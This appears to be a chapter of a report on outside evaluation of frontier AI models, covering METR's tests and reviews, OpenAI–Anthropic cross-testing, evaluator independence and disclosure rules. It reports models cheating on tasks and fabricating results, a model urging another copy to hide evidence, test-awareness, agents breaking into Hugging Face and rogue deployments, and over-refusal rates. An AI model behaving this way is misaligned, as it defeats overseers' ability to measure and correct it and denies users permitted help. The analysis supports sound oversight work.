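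OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that neither Sol nor the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than "Critical". A model could be well past High and still short of Critical, so METR's stated conclusion about Critical is compatible with OpenAI's but doesn't confirm it.

The test was more useful for comparing how often models cheat, which it wasn't designed to measure. OpenAI had noticed the cheating too, and its system card, as quoted by R&D World, reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". But METR runs the same tasks on models from several companies, so it could report that this model cheated more than the others. OpenAI would have had trouble making that comparison credibly. METR added that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats,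 so some of the difference may not come from the model.

The three estimates are also useful. If OpenAI had run a similar test and reported only 11.3 hours, readers would have had no reason to suspect that the figure depended on a scoring rule. Here METR mostly showed how little anyone knew, which is worth knowing, although it isn't what people hope for from a capability test.

An earlier METR test is much closer to plain repetition. After testing GPT-5, METR had concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was testing for. Three months later, it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. Nobody had to change their view much, but METR couldn't have known beforehand that the new model would be on trend.

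### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also examine a developer's argument instead of running a new test. Anthropic has written several risk reports explaining why it believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has published three reviews of whether the evidence supports that conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion each time but often disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning, which makes these reviews the best evidence against the view that outside evaluation is redundant.

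The first review, in October 2025, covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public. According to METR's summary of the review (2025), METR then obtained more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that it was unclear which tasks the claim covered, and that a model might do simple, almost instinctive reasoning about bad goals without writing it down. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was low. Both documents went through several revisions.

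The second review dealt with sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a fairly complete account of how the exchange worked:

- On 11 February, Anthropic sent its draft, and METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.
- On 25 February, METR sent back a draft review.
- On 3 March, Anthropic sent a revised risk report.
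- METR compared the two versions and removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its list.

METR raised two significant issues. The first was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, when they could also come from earlier stages. The second was that Anthropic hadn't made clear what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, so nobody could test whether Opus 4.6 had them. METR dropped both objections after reading the revised version.

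An outside evaluator can also lead a developer to report more than it had planned to. In one small example, METR complained that Anthropic had dismissed an experiment as uninformative without giving the result. Anthropic explained privately that the model had done badly, then added enough information to its revised report to satisfy METR.

METR also had its own evidence from measuring time horizons, where it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its infrastructure and its way of detecting cheating in between. But METR took the cheating, along with examples from elsewhere, as a sign that Anthropic's alignment assessment (its check for harmful goals and behaviour) might be missing things. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) says that the assessment had failed to catch some low-severity misbehaviour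 and that there might be more.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey of sixteen people

METR was most critical in the third review, which covered the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic said the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of Anthropic's automated tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule the ability out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey in detail.

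The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people asked believed it could. But METR notes in its review of the sabotage report that three of them had at first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, and said afterwards that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

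METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended. The accurate summary was that 15 people thought the model probably didn't meet the threshold and one hadn't given a direct answer. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure in a follow-up conversation to give the less alarming answer, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic showed it.

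The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest probability on offer was "less than 50%". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely", and most people wouldn't call a 40% chance very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended asking more employees, but that wouldn't have fixed this problem.

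METR also objected to the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. But a model that can't do that could still speed up research enormously if it did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

In its summary, METR (2026) says that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

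METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its review found that the reasons Anthropic gave were poor and that the conclusion was probably right for other reasons. This matters for the next model because METR could draw on months of public use of Opus 4.6. Anyone deciding whether to release a new model has no such record, and a survey with the same flaws would be just as weak as before.

None of the three reviews changed Anthropic's overall verdict. The second came closest, as Anthropic changed several of the supporting claims after it. The unchanged verdicts are only weak evidence that outside reviews have little effect, because a developer that changes its mind before release may delay the model or add safeguards, then publish only its final, more comfortable conclusion. METR makes the changes visible by publishing its review of the original version alongside its review of the revised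 one.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. The models were already on sale, so this wasn't pre-deployment testing, and the tests mostly measured propensities rather than capabilities. But it is a rare chance to see what an outsider finds when it has as much expertise as the developer and uses an entirely different set of tests.

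OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models through the public API, and each relaxed some of its own models' safety filters so that the other could complete the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They had a version of Claude play a user, invent unusual situations, and hold long conversations with each model, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

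Their main worry was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests when their standing instructions encouraged it. The models gave detailed advice on making bombs and planning attacks at sporting events, and a simple, direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did much better, often matching or beating Anthropic's models, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user.

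OpenAI found weaknesses in Claude too. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. This avoided many false statements but made the models less useful, and the answers they did give were often wrong. They also resisted jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini, though in one set of jailbreak tests the gap between Claude and o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

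OpenAI said that Anthropic's good results for OpenAI's reasoning models resembled what it had already found internally, and that the "external validation reinforces them". It also said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. This is the clearest case of an outside result that merely agreed with the developer's own. Readers can't check how much OpenAI knew beforehand, and companies rarely admit that a rival surprised them, but there is no particular reason to doubt OpenAI's account.

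Anthropic gave the exercise slightly more credit. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's results helped them learn about limitations in their own models. They also argue that designing these tests involves too many choices for any single team to explore. OpenAI's experience supports this argument. OpenAI says some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside the range of its own usual tests, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to the press or the authorities.

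Anthropic's test informed the public, even if OpenAI learned nothing from it. OpenAI may have known that GPT-4.1 would help to plan an attack if its instructions encouraged it, but a customer who reads Anthropic's account learns this from a company with no reason to hide it. The outside test therefore made the problem harder to conceal, even if OpenAI had already found it. A rival does have reasons to exaggerate, and the two companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.

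### Agreement when testers share a method

The cross-test also shows that an outside tester may not use a suitable test. In one evaluation, OpenAI tested whether models keep to their standing instructions when a user tries to talk them out of it. People working for OpenAI had found conversations that defeated particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Both Claude models did even better than o3. OpenAI said it expected this because the attacks had been designed for its own models. Nobody had searched as hard for conversations that would defeat Claude, so Claude's good scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

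In other cases, the tester may share the developer's blind spots, for example because it relies on the developer's tasks and benchmark scores. Its agreement may then add little evidence. In the worked example, an honest developer's negative result leaves a 2.3% chance of danger, and agreement from such a tester might lower that only to 2%.

Changing the tester won't remove errors that come from the model. If a model behaves well in every test because it has noticed that it is being tested, the developer and the outside evaluator will reach the same wrong conclusion. One of METR's main objections to Anthropic's sabotage report was that Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected Opus 4.6 to be able to recognise as artificial. METR's own tests are open to the same objection, since it saw considerable awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

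OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because a company that catches clumsy misconduct would probably also notice more serious kinds. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't show whether a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

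Sharing a method does have one advantage, which is that it lets an outsider check whether the developer reported its result honestly. The outsider should copy the developer's test as closely as possible, because the developer could blame any difference in the result on a difference in the method. Checking whether the test was any good requires changing the method. If Tarn first runs Merrow's 40 tasks exactly as Merrow did and the model completes 14, as Merrow reported, Merrow told the truth about its score. If Tarn then lets the model test its code and try again, and it completes 22, Merrow's test was too weak. With only the first run, a reader wouldn't know whether 14 was the model's limit, and with only the second, whether Merrow had been careless or dishonest.

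## How independent are the evaluators?

An outside test can expose a developer that hides bad results only if the tester is free to report what it found. If Merrow can rewrite Tarn's report, or if Tarn expects to lose its access after an awkward one, readers should put less weight on Tarn's agreement with Merrow. People tend to argue about whether an evaluator is independent as though there were a single yes-or-no answer. Six narrower questions are easier to check:

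- Who pays the evaluator, in money or in kind?
- Who chooses the tests?
- Who decides what the evaluator can see, and for how long?
- Who approves the text of the report?
- Who can end the arrangement, and will the public hear about it?
- What personal or professional ties does the evaluator have to the developer?

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others. Suppose Tarn takes no money from Merrow but needs its approval to publish, while a rival firm charges Merrow a large fee and can publish whatever it likes. Readers may learn more from the rival, even though Tarn looks more independent.

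### METR's money and ties

Donors provide most of METR's money. On its website, METR thanks the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and many others, and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In *Updates*, METR reports raising around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much money from donors, METR doesn't have to please developers to pay its staff.

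METR does accept help in kind. Developers give it access to their models and "significant free tokens" (the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill for a model's work). METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the providers. The free tokens subsidise METR's research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Still, METR depends on developers much more for access than for money, because it could probably buy many of the tokens it needs with its $71 million but can't get early access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

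Personal ties are harder to check, because the field is small and people move between its organisations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. In 2022, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for ARC, which then included METR's team. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. None of this shows that anyone softened a result. METR's policy is to try to reduce conflicts of interest and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also describes a conflict policy.

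Donors can also influence an evaluator. METR aims to warn the world early of catastrophic risks from AI, and many of its donors presumably share that concern. They may welcome a worrying finding more than a reassuring one, which would push METR in the opposite direction from any pressure by developers.

Outsiders can't see all of METR's relationships. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels, and its policy covers funding and relations with AI companies as well as access to unreleased models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename for the project. Few developers would share secrets without such rules, but they also make readers rely on what METR chooses to disclose about itself.

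METR's labels for its evaluations help readers only a little in judging independence. Of the 15 entries on its list, 12 are labelled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". The "Partnership" label covers the 2023 work under a non-disclosure agreement, the report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had to approve, and the summary for Claude Opus 5.5 that Anthropic could edit. Readers need the terms printed in each report to tell these arrangements apart.

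A developer can also influence an evaluation by controlling the evaluators' access and time. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from incomplete records.

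OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The two evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that, while drafting and redacting, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. That concern is reasonable, but it gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient with the developer even when there is no payment.

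### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best case to examine because it is unusually frank about the pressures on METR. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they couldn't make it very hard to stop.

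The work went roughly as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR ran its tests and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the text.

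METR largely chose the tests, but the companies had more control over everything else. The *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 lists four of METR's own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges.

A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of any non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten developers under this rule and finds serious weaknesses at four. If two of those four withdraw, the report covers eight developers, and the share with serious weaknesses falls from 40% to 25%. Readers would get too favorable an impression even if every sentence in the report were true.

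The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls "a subjective judgment call". Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR says its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions and was one reason it offered the silent exit.

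METR also left out some unflattering claims, which it says were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. A careful researcher might drop such claims anyway, so the important question is whether METR was equally strict with flattering ones. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This seems the bigger loss, since a customer or regulator would want to know whether one of the four was worse than the others.

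METR stands by its conclusions and says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. The companies couldn't block the report, and METR had more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. In its progress report, METR says this access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. But it also says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

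The conclusion is some evidence of independence. METR reported publicly that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly slip out of control on a small scale, and that it expected the problem to grow substantially within months. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please the companies would probably have written a more favorable report. So the report deserves a fair amount of trust on its main conclusion, but much less as a guide to how the companies compare or what METR saw but didn't mention.

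A reader commented on METR's online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably true of any single evaluation, since a company that drops one can usually release its model anyway. But companies also want the credibility a respected evaluator brings, especially after an embarrassing incident, and METR can use that to bargain for better terms.

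### Better terms, less evidence

METR's next large exercise was longer and covered only Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

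| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main question | Could internal AI agents start a rogue deployment? | How much is AI speeding up AI research? |
| Redaction | Companies could redact their own non-public information | Anthropic could do the same |
| What METR told readers about redactions | Mentioned them only if highly relevant to its conclusions | Stated that Anthropic had made them, and listed important evidence it could and could not discuss |
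| Effect of redactions | None important to the conclusions, except where noted | Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing |

METR was more open about redactions this time but could show readers less of the evidence. It was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

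Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He may well be right, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, so readers can't tell how much of it was for safety.

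METR still published conclusions Anthropic might have preferred to leave out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

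METR could say this because it had also read the private version. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement wasn't exactly false, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

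The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, though investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. In May, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report. That review is a clearer test of METR's willingness to find fault with a partner, but METR didn't examine in it whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence it relied on.

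### Government institutes and paid contractors

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so developers can't cut their budgets, but developers still decide whether to give them early access to models. Both bodies also belong to government departments that want the AI industry to grow, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the US Department of Commerce. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would not interfere with the companies. Officials who work for him might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses one of those companies.

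Non-profits also receive government money. The UK institute is one of METR's funders, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

Commercial contractors have the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025.

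Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. The joint business group is more of a worry, because a harsh report on Claude could hurt sales that Accenture hopes to make with Anthropic. Such a firm can still do honest and useful work, particularly if its main job is to find problems for Anthropic to fix, but a favourable report from it should reassure outsiders less.

| | METR, for the Frontier Risk Report | UK and US government institutes | Faculty, at Anthropic |
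|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Taxpayers | Anthropic |
| Who chooses the tests? | METR | The institutes, within the access they get | Unsettled when announced |
| Who controls access? | The companies | The companies | Anthropic |
| Who approves the text? | METR, using non-public facts the companies had cleared | Depends on the agreement | Unsettled when announced |
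| Can the developer withdraw? | Yes, silently before clearing any facts | Yes, where access is voluntary | Yes |
| Main outside tie | Needs good relations for future access | Departments that also promote the industry | Joint business group with Anthropic |

None of the three controls its own access to the models, which may be why the most heated arguments about independence in 2026 have been about access and publication rather than fees.

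### What financial auditors have

Companies listed on a stock exchange choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. An auditor who is too strict risks losing the client, and the temptation to be lenient grows if the same firm also sells the client other services. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts.

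In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor, and set up a body to inspect auditors' work. The audited company still pays the auditor, so the conflict of interest remains, but these rules limit it. Auditors can also count on demand for audits, because a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another.

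METR takes no fee, which puts it in a better position than an accounting firm, but it is worse off in most other respects. No established body inspects its work, and a developer that has a dispute with METR may be able to continue without any outside evaluator.

Evaluators also lack agreed rules to apply, whereas two accountants who disagree about a company's profit can at least look up the same accounting standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in her own name, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Developers don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, she says, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on judgement. Independence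 then matters more than it does in accounting, because a small bias in judgement is hard for anyone else to spot, especially when the evidence is secret.

### Access and levels of assurance

An evaluator that can only send a model prompts has to rely on the developer for almost all other information about it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that such an evaluator has to look for failures by trial and error and often can't tell what caused them. With access to the weights, it could search for harmful prompts systematically, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and study the model's internal workings.

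"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should also see things outside the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. METR's experience supports this. It learned from Anthropic's private risk report, not from querying Claude, that Anthropic's public statement about its research speed sounded more certain than the company was.

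Developers object that deep access could leak trade secrets or the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues reply that technical limits, secure sites and contracts can reduce this risk, as they do in other industries. This is probably right, but deep access makes evaluators less independent, because the more an evaluator sees, the more the developer wants to control what it publishes. Anthropic's redactions in the autumn are an example. Deep access makes an evaluator's conclusions better informed but can leave readers with less evidence to check.

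Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, has since proposed with colleagues four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading how much confidence an audit deserves (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The levels range from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would help readers who now see only that an outsider "reviewed" a model. METR said after its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report that its practices wouldn't be robust against a developer trying to game the review. That review should presumably get a low grade, even though METR did it carefully and published its disagreements.

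An assurance grade doesn't show who employs the auditor. A company could pay a friendly firm to monitor it continuously, and readers would still want to know about the payment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

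Six days later, researchers and evaluators wrote in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wrote that companies should use several evaluators, give them the access of highly privileged employees, and let them speak directly to the board. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

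The signatories also wanted protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that an evaluator could rely on after an unflattering report. They included Brundage, Stephen Casper, Nathan Lambert and Stella Biderman, all of whom signed in a personal capacity. Lambert and Biderman were among the critics who had objected to the Stanford-led index's idea of transparency. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. The partnership includes a joint business group, so it seems to fail the condition about other commercial business.

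The pledges proved hard to put into contracts. The Reuters story in The Indian Express, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, said that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. It also said the companies were considering having their own staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Employees would probably speak less freely with a colleague watching. The ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare them, which is one of the few things an outsider can do better than a developer. Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

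By 15 October, Anthropic had reached an agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story, says that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. The last exclusion may matter, because METR had used information about model design as evidence in its Frontier Risk Report.

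The agreement is a clear improvement on the unannounced exits and redactions of the spring. It came too late to cover most of METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research, which began in August. McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded evaluators. The first reports under the new terms will show whether "narrowly defined" redactions leave readers with more evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator the rights METR has. It is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier. According to NDTV, it has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report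 and is now reviewing a chapter of the August one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic understandably wants more experience of working with an evaluator first, but this gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in its current review.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI gives each evaluator only the internal resources its assessment needs.

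Under terms Apollo has published, six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

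The rule about employees could protect OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence an embedded evaluator can get. Even without the rule, staff may be nervous about talking. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard about the firings may be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

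Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, with a desk and access to internal records, much as METR now has at Anthropic. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't remove them after a bad report.

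## What the public learns, and what the law requires

An evaluator working inside the company may see almost everything, but the public sees only what gets published. For most outside tests, that is a passage in a system card, and some testers also publish a report. Several laws and codes now cover outside testing, but their requirements differ considerably, and few guarantee that the public will see any results.

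### Three tests, as a reader finds them

METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 left a fairly good public record, because METR posted its own summary of each. By contrast, Google's November 2025 launch announcement for Gemini 3 named three outside assessors and said that the UK AI Security Institute had received early access, but gave none of their findings. The last column below shows only what a reader would learn from that announcement. Google also publishes longer safety documents, so it may have disclosed more elsewhere.

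| | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | METR | METR | Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode |
| Version tested | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | A version available before release | Not mentioned |
| Time and access | June 2026, with the model's raw reasoning | Ten business days through the API | Not mentioned |
| Method | More than 100 coding tasks, with cheating scored in three ways | Five tasks, including a contest to train a small model | Not mentioned |
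| Result | No reliable time horizon, but judged unable to fully automate AI research | Preliminary, and consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about AI research | Not mentioned |
| Tester's own account | Yes, with OpenAI's approval | Yes, after Anthropic could edit it | Not mentioned |
| Closest of the four cases | Case 4: the tester publishes its results | Between case 3 (the developer's words) and case 4 | Case 2: the developer mentions the test without results |

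The first two columns differ less than they seem to, because both sides had to agree in each case. OpenAI could have refused to approve METR's text, and METR could have refused to sign off on Anthropic's edits. A reader who trusts METR not to endorse a misleading summary can therefore use either one. A reader who sees only Anthropic's one-sentence summary in the system card is in case 3.

Some test results reach the public with little information about how the testing was done. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during "a limited time window" in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The most useful part of the record is METR's warning that measurements in this range are unstable, because only five of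 its 228 tasks take a person that long. But METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for Mythos, and "limited" could mean two days or three weeks, which makes it hard to judge how well METR brought out the model's abilities.

A tester's own account can also be unhelpful. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had "early, unbounded access" to Mythos and to models from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the company claimed that three weeks of analysis with such models matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. This counts as case 4, since the tester itself published the result. But Palo Alto Networks sells protection against attacks, so it benefits if people believe that AI has made attackers more dangerous. Readers also can't judge the comparison without knowing what the company counted as a match.

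### What governments keep to themselves

Government tests can be harder still to follow. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes published joint reports with scores from their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They don't have to do the same for every model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the US institute had tested o3's abilities in biology and cyberattack, but a list of subjects doesn't show how the model did. Google's announcement didn't even list the subjects the UK institute had examined.

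Government testers may have better reasons than companies do to keep results private. They may know things about weapons that they can't publish, and a developer may give them a less restricted model if it knows the results will stay private. An unpublished test can still do some good if it persuades the developer to fix something, but the public can't tell whether that happened.

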